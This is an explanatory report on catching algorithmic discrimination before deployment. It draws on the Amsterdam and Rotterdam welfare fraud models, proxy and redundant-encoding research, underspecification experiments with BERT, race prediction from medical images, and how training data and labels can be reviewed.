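# Preventing algorithmic discrimination before deployment when a model's learned correlations cannot be predicted

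## Background: how a model comes to discriminate and what can be checked beforehand

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unfairly disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Banks use automated systems to decide on loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and welfare offices use them to choose whom to investigate. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives the decision rules from records of past cases instead of developers writing them by hand. The resulting model is a set of correlations, some of which may be linked to sex or ethnicity even though nobody chose or foresaw them. To prevent such discrimination, an organisation has to examine the data, the model and its results before the model decides real cases,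 without knowing exactly what to look for.

### From past cases to a score

Amsterdam spent several years on a model to pick out new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and documentation, describes the process. The developers started from applications that city staff had already investigated. Each record held features, which are the items of information the model receives about a person, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict. Here the label was whether the application had turned out to be worth investigating. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a government website, lists 15 data points. None of the features stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background.

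Training is a search for the formula that best predicts the labels of those past cases from their features. Lighthouse Reports also examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to look for welfare fraud. Its formula consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of up to nine questions about a person (for example, whether the person is a woman), and the answers lead to a number. The training program builds the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors that remain on the past cases. The person's risk score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. City staff supplied 315 inputs and a stock of old cases labeled "fraud" or "no fraud" (honest mistakes counted as fraud too), but they did not write the questions. The training program determined which inputs to use and how much each should count.

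A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a threshold. Amsterdam sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Rotterdam ranked all its welfare recipients by score and referred the top 10 percent, so the size of the flagged group did not depend on how high the scores were. In both cities, a flag allowed an investigator to demand bank statements or visit the person at home, but it did not trigger an automatic refusal. In Rotterdam, small errors found this way led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. A lender's model works similarly. It learns from past loans, with default as the label, and the bank refuses applicants who score above a threshold.

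Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on general text, and an organisation can then use one in such decisions by asking it in ordinary language to rate or rank people. Nobody chooses features or labels for the particular task, but the model still produces a recommendation, and someone has to decide how to use it.

The organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the one that uses it to make decisions is its deployer. Amsterdam was both. An employer that buys screening software is only a deployer and may never see the data used to develop it.

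### Why intent is usually absent

This procedure can produce discrimination even if the developer is not prejudiced. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained that data miners instruct the computer to find whichever details of an employee's record best separate the good employees from the rest, instead of choosing those details themselves. Kim (2017) points out in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that the search uses any statistical relationship in the data, whether or not anyone understands the reason for it. If a feature is correlated with the label and is also more common in one ethnic group, that group's scores will shift.

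Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, shows that a model can discriminate without anyone intending it. For example, an employer who wants a model to find good employees might define a good employee as someone who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and bad public transport will make them late more often, and the model will rate them lower even when they outperform their colleagues in everything else. A model can also reproduce prejudice from past decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from its old admission files, and the program disadvantaged women and applicants with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who made the earlier selections had done so.

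Someone could deliberately hide prejudice in a model by choosing inputs that stand in for ethnicity. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Barocas and Selbst, treats this as the lesser worry for two reasons. The first is that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a complex and costly disguise. The point about cost is weaker now, since models are far cheaper to build than in 2015. The second reason, which still holds, is that unintended discrimination is likely to be much more common and is easier to overlook. Barocas and Selbst call it an "emergent property" of the algorithm's use and add that its source can be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court.

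### Direct and indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a company announces that it will not recruit people of a certain skin colour. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The rough equivalents in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) traces the idea of indirect discrimination to the US Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power.

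Indirect discrimination does not depend on intent, so the concept fits models much better than intentional discrimination does. An early ruling in a lawsuit against Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, shows the difference. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time. According to *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a defence of the doctrine by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US civil rights coalition, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because it saw too little sign of intent, but let his disparate impact claims proceed.

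Under the EU's directives, a rule that disadvantages a group can still be lawful if the organisation shows that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are "appropriate and necessary". A welfare office can easily show a legitimate aim, because it is entitled to look for incorrect claims, but it would find the means harder to justify. According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the city's model was only 50 percent better than picking people at random. An office would have trouble showing that such a weak tool was necessary if the burden fell mainly on one ethnic group.

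US employment law reaches a similar result in three steps. The claimant shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then responds that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which here means another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disadvantage to the protected group. Kim finds the employer's defense almost meaningless for models, because a model that consists of correlations with job performance is job-related by construction. It matters more whether those correlations reflect causes, and so give a reliable basis for predicting how future applicants will perform.

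EU law allows only a closed list of exceptions for direct discrimination, so it matters whether a model discriminates directly or indirectly. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, expects courts to treat a model's reliance on place of residence as indirect discrimination in most cases, unless they consider residence "inextricably" linked with ethnic origin. Rotterdam's model used language variables, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination on the basis of origin to select people as high risk by the language they speak.

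Anyone planning a check also has to decide which groups to compare, and legal lists of protected characteristics differ. The EU directives cover six: sex, race or ethnic origin, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and age. The European Convention on Human Rights has a longer list that ends with "other status", which allows judges to extend it.

### Four ways to count the people a model picks

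Claimants often need statistics to show that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group, and developers need the same statistics to anticipate the problem. Suppose a welfare office runs its model on 1,000 applications and staff then check them all, flagged or not. They find nothing wrong with 800 applications and something wrong with 200. The model had flagged 200 applications, 80 of them wrongly.

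| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Something wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from this table.

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model picks: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of faultless applicants whom the model flags: 80 of 800, or 10%.
- The false positive share is the share of all applicants whom the model flags wrongly: 80 of 1,000, or 8%.
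- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants whom the model flagged wrongly: 80 of 200, or 40%.

The last three measures all count the same 80 people but divide by different numbers. The false positive rate is the chance that an applicant who has done nothing wrong will be investigated, and the false discovery rate is the share of an investigator's visits that prove pointless. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unwarranted investigations evenly across groups.

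The false positive rate is also the hardest to measure. The office can calculate the other three from a head count and the results of investigating the people it flagged. For the false positive rate, it must also learn how many of the unflagged people were faultless, which means investigating people the model gave it no reason to suspect. Sometimes even the results for flagged people are unavailable. Lighthouse Reports could compare how often Rotterdam's model put different groups in the top tenth, but had no figures on its accuracy for each group.

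To detect discrimination with these numbers, the office has to calculate them separately for each group. In Amsterdam's first model, the false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones (44% against 26%), but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants (40% against 33%). Both comparisons are correct. They can differ in this way when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait in question (in the table above, 20% of applicants had something wrong).

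### Before the harm or after it

An ex-ante measure is a step an organisation takes to prevent harm before a system decides real cases at full scale. An ex-post remedy, such as a complaint, lawsuit, fine or correction, comes after the harm has occurred. Mary Louis, a Black woman in the United States with 16 years of perfect rent payments, had to rely on an ex-post remedy. A landlord turned her down because of a score from the company SafeRent, whose algorithm failed to properly count the housing voucher that would have covered much of her rent. Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of such vouchers. The case ended in a settlement of almost $2.3 million and a promise of outside validation for future scoring systems. Testing the algorithm on a few hundred voucher holders before release might well have exposed the fault.

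Most people in her position never sue. Someone whose bank refuses a loan online does not see the reason and cannot tell whether the bank refuses a larger share of women than of men. Xenidis uses Milano and Prunkl's term "epistemic fragmentation" for the way such systems isolate people from one another, so that they cannot compare experiences and notice a pattern. Under European law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none. But the claimant still has to find those facts, and when a model is involved, they are in the deployer's files. The Council of Europe's member governments acknowledge in *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026) that people affected by AI systems find violations hard to detect and prove.

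Scale is the other reason to act early. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose cases they handle. Rotterdam's model scored all of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with the same formula, so a mistaken correlation would affect everyone with the same combination of features. Because the formula is fixed, an office can also test a finished model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, which it cannot do with its staff. A fair test has to include the process the model would replace, since that process may also be biased. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men.

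The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that companies test their models before release because they could be sued. The coalition advocates for the legal doctrine that allows such lawsuits, but the Rotterdam case makes its argument hard to dismiss. The city's code included a script to test whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among high scorers, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

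An organisation that does want to check has six occasions, roughly in this order:

1. It can review the training data before any model exists, asking whom the past cases cover and who decided on the labels.
2. It can go through the inputs for proxies, meaning features that reveal membership of a protected group singly or together, and decide which to keep.
3. Once there is a trained model, it can test the results on further cases and compare the rates group by group.
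4. If the gaps are too wide, it can correct the model or choose a less discriminatory one.
5. It can search for disadvantaged groups and harmful correlations that nobody had thought to list.
6. It can try the system on real cases before full release. Amsterdam did this twice, first with reinvestigations that had no consequences for the applicants, then from June to August 2023 in a pilot that did.

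## Why the correlations a model will use cannot be listed in advance

Each of these six steps would be easier if someone could list in advance the correlations the model will rely on. Organisations do keep lists of suspect features, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies, reports that they often sort variables into green, yellow and red. The paper names postcodes, surnames and occupations as neutral-looking features that can carry the same information as the protected characteristic. Such a list is useful, but it will be incomplete for several reasons.

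### Weak clues add up

After an organisation deletes the column for ethnicity, the remaining features may still contain that information. Barocas and Selbst call this redundant encoding. Sometimes a single feature is enough, as when a name on a CV reveals the applicant's gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts this with a browsing history, which reveals gender only through a combination of many items.

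Weak clues accumulate quickly. Suppose members of a minority make up 20% of applicants and a model receives ten yes/no features. On each feature, "yes" is 1.5 times as common among members as among everyone else, such as 45% compared with 30%. One "yes" raises the probability that an applicant belongs to the minority from 20% to only 27%, so a reviewer who checks the features one at a time will find nothing alarming.

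The combined effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The odds of membership start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the features are independent of one another within each group, every "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.5. For an applicant with ten of them:

0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.25 × 58 ≈ 14.4

Odds of 14.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 14.4/15.4, or about 94%.

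Very few applicants will have all ten, so it also matters how well the features separate the two groups overall. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the percentages above, one feature has an AUC of 0.575. Scoring applicants by how many of ten such features they have gives about 0.76, and using a hundred features gives about 0.99.

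Reviewing combinations of features soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and more than five million triples, and each tree in that model could combine up to nine answers. Amsterdam's 15 data points form only 105 pairs and 455 triples, which a team could review, so keeping a model small makes it easier to check. The team would still need to decide how strongly a feature or set of features must correlate with a protected characteristic before it becomes worrying, and Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, sees no obvious way to determine this. Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, adds that when a model uses a hundred features, a disparity can emerge from the way they interact without any one of them causing it.

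The calculation is an overstatement because real features overlap. A postcode and an income carry partly the same information, so the second adds less when a model already has the first. Cheng measured this in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, using the electronic health records of more than 7.7 million patients. Adding the health data to names and addresses provided little extra information about race and ethnicity, and the predictions remained noisy. This is good evidence against the idea that a model with enough features will reconstruct ethnicity almost perfectly.

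Health data can indicate a patient's race even without names and addresses. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients by age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. They then trained models to distinguish the two groups from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The groups barely differed on any of these measurements. A typical heart rate was 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients, and a typical oxygen reading was 99% against 98%. Yet the tuned decision-tree model had an AUC of 0.74, close to that of the ten weak features in the example. A simpler model that only adds up weighted measurements reached 0.61. Much of the information therefore lay in combinations and thresholds that a weighted sum cannot represent.

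The oxygen reading contributed most. Hospitals usually take it with a pulse oximeter, a finger-clip sensor whose accuracy is affected by skin colour. When Velichkovska and colleagues instead used oxygen values from an arterial line, in a model whose only other inputs were heart and breathing rates, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Part of the ethnic signal therefore came from measurement error.

### What training does when a useful characteristic is missing

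Redundant encoding makes it possible for a model to reconstruct a protected characteristic, and *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) explains why a model would do so. If membership of a protected group helps to predict the label but the developer withholds that membership from the model, training for accuracy will tend to make the model infer it from the remaining data.

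Suppose 10% of male drivers and 5% of female drivers make an insurance claim each year, and the law forbids the insurer to use sex. The insurer knows who subscribes to a certain magazine. Reading it has no effect on driving, but 80% of subscribers are men and 80% of non-subscribers are women. Subscribers will then have a claim rate of 9% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 5%) and non-subscribers one of 6%. A model trained to predict claims accurately will therefore give subscribers a higher risk score. Each further feature that distinguishes men from women will move the scores closer to the 10% and 5% that sex itself would have produced. Women who subscribe will pay more because most subscribers are men. In this example, the subscription improves the predictions only because the model isn't given each driver's sex.

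Whether this happens depends on why membership predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz begin with cases in which membership causes the outcome. People with a certain mutation almost always develop Huntington's disease, so a model without access to genetic tests could gain accuracy from family history or visits to a support group's website. In other cases, membership stands in for a cause that is hard to measure. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. Few insurers have had direct data on how carefully people drive, but as they collect more data on sudden braking, proxies for sex may lose their predictive value.

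Group membership can also stand in for something that is easy to measure but missing from the data. If a job requires tall people and the application form does not ask for height, a model might use viewing habits to infer sex, and sex to infer height. Once the form asks for height, inferring sex no longer improves the prediction. If group membership is unrelated to the outcome, a model cannot use it as a proxy in this way, although a feature may still disadvantage a group by coincidence.

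The argument therefore holds only if membership improves the prediction beyond what the other features already provide, the developer withholds it, the remaining features together reveal it to some extent, and there is enough training data for the pattern to stand out from chance. Prince and Schwarcz consider the result virtually inevitable when membership predicts the outcome in a way that no available neutral data can capture more directly. That is too strong as a general statement, since the noisy predictions in the health records suggest that a model may reconstruct membership only partially. The argument also applies beyond their examples, because membership only has to predict the recorded label. It does so when the labels record prejudiced decisions, like those in the British medical school's admission files, even if the groups do not really differ.

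Few developers could say beforehand which of these situations they are in. Prince and Schwarcz use life expectancy to show why. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because of differences in smoking, drinking and workplace hazards, and probably also because of social roles that nobody can measure well. A life insurer's model that uses social media likes as a proxy for sex would capture all of these factors. Better data on smoking would remove only some of the proxy's value.

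A feature can also correlate strongly with membership in a protected group without the model using it as a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a legal paper on direct discrimination by algorithms, separates proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is how well someone could reconstruct a protected characteristic from a feature, and proxy use is whether the model relies on the feature in that way. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that a variable can correlate highly with sex but have no proxy power in a particular model. A list of features that correlate with sex would therefore include some that do no harm and miss harmful combinations.

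### Equally accurate models that rely on different correlations

Even a developer who knew everything about the data could not tell which of the available correlations the finished model will use. If two features rise and fall together in the past cases, a model can predict equally well from either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with about the same accuracy on test cases. Which model the developer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines, for instance, the model's starting values.

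They demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies on the same text with different seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to the task of determining which of two people in a sentence a pronoun referred to, again changing only the seed. The 100 resulting models had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

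The researchers then gave the models sentences that mentioned someone's occupation and contained "he" or "she", always worded so that it was clear whom the pronoun meant. For each occupation, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the model's estimate of the probability that it referred to the person in that occupation, and compared this with the share of women who do the job in the United States. In a model that ignored gender, the two would be uncorrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models, and a model's accuracy barely predicted its correlation (rank correlation 0.08). Models adapted from the same original copy tended to have similar correlations, so some of the variation arose before they were trained for the task.

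BERT is tiny by today's standards, so these figures should not be applied to current systems. But the mechanism can operate at any model size, because it needs only a test that many different models can pass equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found weaker signs of it in a medical system that classified skin conditions. Accuracy on the four skin types they examined varied among ten versions with different seeds, but only one type showed variation that seemed unlikely to be due to chance.

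For a welfare office or an employer, this means that a clean test result applies to one trained model, not to the procedure that produced it. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same code and the same data, someone has to test it again. The experiment also shows that a model can be accurate without strong gender correlations, so a developer who trains several versions may find one that is just as good and less discriminatory.

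### Signals that people cannot perceive

Reviewers can list only the signals they recognise, and some data contain signals that no expert can see. In the best-known example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally considered almost impossible. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the models achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 when tested on new images from the same collection and on images from the others. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

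The researchers then ruled out the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, hardly better than chance. Diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone-density information from the X-rays made little difference. In most cases, the models could predict race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. They even performed well on images that had been filtered until no anatomy was discernible.

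Later work has explained part of the result. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that the distribution of grey tones in an X-ray is enough to predict race, and that the position in which staff take the X-ray contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a method for describing differences between sets of medical images in words, attributes the predictions largely to non-biological factors such as how hospitals acquire the images. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions were less accurate, did not carry over well between hospitals and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

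This does not fully explain the X-ray findings. Gichoya and colleagues also trained models on images from a single type of equipment and a single hospital location, and the models still predicted race well. Differences in equipment or location can't explain that result, although staff at one hospital may still position patients differently. The cause is still partly unknown four years later, a long delay for a developer who has to decide whether a feature is safe.

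The researchers in the 2022 study trained their models to predict race, which a model trained to detect disease may not necessarily learn to do. Sutariya and Petersen trained an ordinary diagnostic model, froze it, and measured how well its internal representation of an X-ray could predict race. The AUC was 0.64 on images from the same hospital and 0.62 on images from another. The test sets differ from those in the 2022 study, but these AUCs are so much lower that the diagnostic model seems to have made little use of most of the signal. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.59 with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but it did not help on images from the first hospital.

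A model that ranks images about equally well for each race can still give patients of one race more false alarms. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that had recorded patients' race. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference at either hospital in AUC, which here measures how well a model ranked images with a given finding above images without it. But when all patients shared one threshold for a positive result, 107 of the 117 models had significantly different false positive rates between races at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6.

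The pattern also appeared when Lotfinia and colleagues used an untrained image-processing network with random settings, so it cannot come only from what such networks learn in advance. Their study does not establish whether the scores shift because of racial signals in the images or because of other differences between the patients. Not knowing the cause is less of an obstacle to prevention than it seems, because a hospital would have found the problem by comparing false positive rates by race. It would have missed the problem if it had checked only how well the model ranked patients.

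### Language models and training text that nobody can review

The developer of a scoring model can count the features and examine the past cases. An employer that uses a large language model to rank job applications can usually do neither. The provider trained the model on a vast amount of text that the employer cannot inspect. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in 2018 that organisations often deploy systems for which others have already made many important choices, and that the effects of those choices may become apparent only in use. This is even more true of organisations that deploy language models than of those he was describing.

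The application is free text. It contains names, hobbies, career gaps and turns of phrase, and the model can respond to any of them or to any combination of them. Nobody can count the combinations because free text has no fixed set of features.

Prince and Schwarcz's argument also applies less well to language models. Developers train these models first of all to predict words, not job performance, and a CV often states or implies the applicant's sex and age, so that information isn't withheld from the model. The models learn stereotypes from their training text. A model that has to fill in missing words can gain accuracy by learning which words usually occur together, including those that writers tend to associate with women or with a particular ethnic group.

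How strongly a model learns stereotypes also depends partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues tested five copies of BERT by having them complete texts with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical or a nonsensical option. The copies varied more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they avoided nonsense. The training task had determined fairly precisely what makes a sentence sensible, but had left more room for stereotypes to vary. On a score combining both measures, the copies differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the six best models on the public leaderboard at the time, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

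A deployer has to learn about a language model's correlations by changing the input and comparing the outputs. Researchers have found racial and gender bias in models' hiring decisions this way, some of it triggered by cues as subtle as dialect.

### Three degrees of predictability

Swisher quotes Ignacio Cofone's view that the proxies an algorithm might identify are difficult and "sometimes impossible" to predict. Prince and Schwarcz consider it "immensely difficult, if not impossible" to say in advance how likely a given system is to discriminate by proxy. These legal scholars are right that nobody can write a complete list of proxies, but many are easy to predict, and a developer who missed those could not fairly blame the technology.

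People who know the field can foresee some correlations. Banks in the United States once refused to serve neighbourhoods that were mainly Black, a practice known as redlining, often because they knew that an address revealed race. Kim describes a company that found that the distance between home and work strongly predicted how long employees stayed. Anyone familiar with residential segregation in American cities would expect a hiring model to disadvantage some ethnic groups if it used this distance. These are cases of redundant encoding in which one feature carries most of the information. Such cases seem to matter a great deal, since names and addresses accounted for most of what the health records revealed about race.

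Prince and Schwarcz's mechanism is also partly foreseeable. A car insurer that knows sex predicts claims can expect a model without access to sex to use substitutes, even if the insurer cannot say which ones. Domain experts can identify a postcode as suspicious, but they can rarely predict how much a particular model will rely on it once 314 other inputs are available.

Other correlations can be found only by testing. These include weak clues that add up and signals that people cannot perceive. No clinician looking at a heart rate of 87 would have thought of ethnicity. Testing is also needed to find the effects of underspecification, because nothing in the shared code or data of the 100 BERT models indicated which of them would rely most on gender. All of these were straightforward to measure once someone had the trained model, suitable cases and a record of the relevant characteristic. But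 a test covers only the groups and cues that someone decided to include.

Some correlations appear only in use, because the test cases did not include the situation that brings them out. These too come mainly from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed, and left images from one type of camera out of the training data. The versions' accuracy varied more on that camera than on the standard test. Two versions gave almost equally reliable risk estimates on each of the four camera types used in training, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. If clinics serving mainly one ethnic group had used the fifth type, the choice of seed would have particularly affected that group, and no test on images from the other four could have revealed it.

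The researchers found the difference in advance only because they had set one camera aside. That works for changes somebody can imagine, such as new equipment or a different mix of applicants, and is one reason to try a system on real cases before full release. Language models are harder to prepare for because applicants can write things that no test case contained, and a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or appearance.

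## Reviewing the training data

A data reviewer asks where the past cases came from, who is missing from them, who decided the labels, what the labels stand in for, and how outcomes differ between groups. These questions don't require guessing which correlations the model will learn, because the faults they uncover would mislead almost any model trained on the same records. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and public services, to look for possible biases and gaps in their data.

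### Where the records come from

A welfare office knows whether an application was faulty only if someone investigated it, and a bank knows whether a borrower would default only if it made the loan. The training data therefore cover people someone had already chosen to investigate or lend to, and the reviewer has to find out how those people were chosen.

Rotterdam's file covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that some of these people were selected at random and others were investigated after anonymous tips. Others were checked because they belonged to a category that changed every year, such as all men in one postcode. The city would not give details of how it had selected the people in the file.

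How people were selected for the training data matters even if every record is correct. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women on welfare break the rules. The welfare office investigates 1,000 men picked at random and finds 100 violations. It also investigates 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, which are right 40% of the time, and finds 400. A model trained on these records will learn that women are four times as likely as men to break the rules.

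A reviewer should worry if the file doesn't record why each investigation began, or if the recorded reasons differ by group. Another warning sign is an outcome that is far more common in the file than in the ordinary caseload. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases had the label "investigation worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of recipients.

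Randomly selected cases are the most valuable part of such a file, because they show how common violations are in each group without the influence of tips or hunches. Rotterdam kept selecting some people at random while the model was in use, so it could have compared groups within those cases. An office that has no random cases can investigate a few hundred before building a model.

### Who is missing

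The reviewer then counts the people in the file by group and compares each group's share with its share of the population the model will score. Rotterdam's file had 52 people under 27, but it needed about 880 to match their share of the city's welfare recipients. Yet in the journalists' tests, being young raised the risk score more than any other attribute.

Fifty-two people are too few to learn much from. If 26 of them had broken the rules, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true share between 36% and 64%. With 880 people and the same share of rule-breakers, the range would be 47% to 53%. Both ranges assume random selection. If the city mainly investigated young people who had already aroused suspicion, a larger sample would have left the model just as wrong about young people in general.

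A reviewer can find underrepresented groups in minutes by counting the records for each group. The reviewer should also count combinations of characteristics, because a file that looks balanced by sex and by age may still contain hardly any older women.

Individual answers can also be missing. Half the people in Rotterdam's file had a 0 in the field for native language, and when the journalists asked what the 0 meant, the city did not know. A training program treats the 0 like any other answer. If it meant that a caseworker had not asked the question, the model may have learned from caseworkers' habits rather than from people's language. A reviewer can catch this by asking for a written definition of every code in the file.

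### Who decided the labels

Rotterdam counted honest mistakes as fraud. By the city's account, many violations stem from a law that requires recipients to report small changes in their household or finances immediately, through a process many of them do not understand. People who read Dutch poorly are likely to make more of these mistakes, and the file then records them as fraudsters. Julia Dressel, an expert on technology in criminal justice whom the journalists interviewed, said the model learned from such mistakes to associate poor Dutch with fraud.

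In other fields, the label is a professional's opinion. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 article, notes that a recorded diagnosis may reflect the clinician's judgment and the resources available more than any standard criteria. A reviewer can measure how much the labels depend on opinion by giving two experienced staff members the same old files, with names removed, and comparing the labels they assign. If they often disagree, or if one office applies a label far more often than another does in similar cases, the model will learn the habits of whoever did the labelling.

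The same applies to features that staff fill in. Of Rotterdam's 315 inputs, 54 were subjective assessments by caseworkers. One was a field for general comments, which the city converted to 1 if it contained text and 0 if it was blank. The comments "Shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed into a risk model. A reviewer who compared a few of the original notes with the converted column would have noticed the problem.

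### What the label stands in for

A label can be accurate but unsuitable for the model's purpose. The best-known example is a commercial model that US hospitals and insurers used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied such models to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the model's inputs and the patients' later health and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3% for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

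At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

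The developer had excluded race from the inputs, but the label, a patient's total medical spending in the following year, introduced bias. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. The researchers also point to lower trust in doctors and to doctors' prejudices.

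The model predicted this label about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who tested the model only against its own label would have found almost nothing wrong. A reviewer can find the fault without a model by taking a second measure of what the organisation wants to know, here the number of chronic conditions, and checking whether people who are equal on that measure have similar labels whatever their group.

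Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models, again without race as an input, that differed only in their labels. Avoidable cost means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all spending | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
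| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme exists to save money. The choice of label is therefore partly a decision about what the programme is for, and a data scientist shouldn't make it alone.

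Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The researchers report that this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

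Guidance for developers now includes the lesson of that study. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, from 2022, tells reviewers to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. It also describes a stroke model in which sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are common in the records of people who see doctors often. If similar predictors turn up in a trial model, the label may be measuring contact with doctors as well as illness.

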